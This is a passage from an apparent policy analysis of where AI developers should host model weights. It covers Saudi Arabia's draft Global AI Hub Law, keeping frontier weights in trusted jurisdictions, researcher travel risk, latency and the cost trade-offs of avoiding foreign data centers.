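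Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which the communications regulator published for consultation on April 14, 2025, could go further. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three types of hub and data embassies that would host a foreign entity's systems under foreign law. Only the guest country would operate a "private hub", according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). That would remove the local operator, whom a host state normally orders to cooperate, but the guest would still depend on Saudi power, roads and visas.

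A private developer would probably need its own government to negotiate such a hub. Introl, which installs data-center equipment, wrote in *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* that it saw no sign in late 2025 that the United States would be a preferred partner. It also said it was unsettled how Saudi courts would assist in "extended hubs", another of the three types.

The draft seems not to have become law. Introl expected a final text in early 2026, but *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), on the blog Across Africa News, described it as still under review on June 9. Saudi Arabia may now have less reason to hurry. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts had expected the law to help the kingdom obtain restricted American chips. Nvidia then agreed to supply 18,000, although the law had not passed.

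### Keeping the most valuable models elsewhere

The SL5 draft confines the most capable models to isolated systems, each in a single building, and lets lower-risk models run outside them. A developer could extend this rule by keeping its best weights out of countries whose laws it distrusts and sending only models whose loss it could accept.

A model whose weights are already public is the easiest case, because nobody needs to steal them. An older commercial model is a reasonable compromise, since competitors may have caught up with it. A small model trained to imitate the developer's best one needs more care, because it may retain much of the original's value.

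The developer also has to think about where its researchers work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the ideas behind a model, and its measures can restrict travel and remote work. An engineer can remember a model's design, though not its weights. If he works in Shanghai, Chinese officers can question him there even if every server is in Virginia.

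For most users, the added delay is small. Frankfurt is nearly 5,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, and light in a glass fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a request and its reply take at least 50 milliseconds on the cable. Real routes are longer and might take twice that. Few people would notice a tenth of a second before a chatbot starts a reply that takes several seconds to finish. They might notice it in a spoken conversation, and an automated assistant that made 100 requests in sequence would take 10 seconds longer.

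Losing customers could matter more. A developer that served China only from abroad would struggle to sell to operators of critical infrastructure there because of the country's data-storage rules. Emirati government agencies may also insist on local servers. The developer could run a weaker model locally for these customers, but they might choose a competitor that offers its best one.

The largest drawback is probably lost capacity. Computer Weekly described Saudi plans for several hundred thousand Nvidia chips using 500 megawatts, and Stargate UAE is meant to reach 1,000 megawatts. A developer that can't find as much power elsewhere may have to wait. Carnegie's estimate for an American site suggests that a year's delay could cost more than $500 million per 100 megawatts.

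In the earlier model's illustrative figures, the chance of tampering is 7.2 percent. If tampering always led to theft, the stolen weights would have to be worth about $7 billion to the developer before the expected loss matched a $500 million delay. Many developers would take that risk. But the calculation counts only the developer's losses, and a stolen model could also harm people who had no say in where it was stored.

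Keeping the best weights in the developer's home country also does little to protect users in the host state. If they use a weaker model on a local server, the server's operator may still have to help officials read their prompts. The developer can keep their prompts out of the local data center by serving them from Frankfurt, but German law applies to the servers that receive the prompts.
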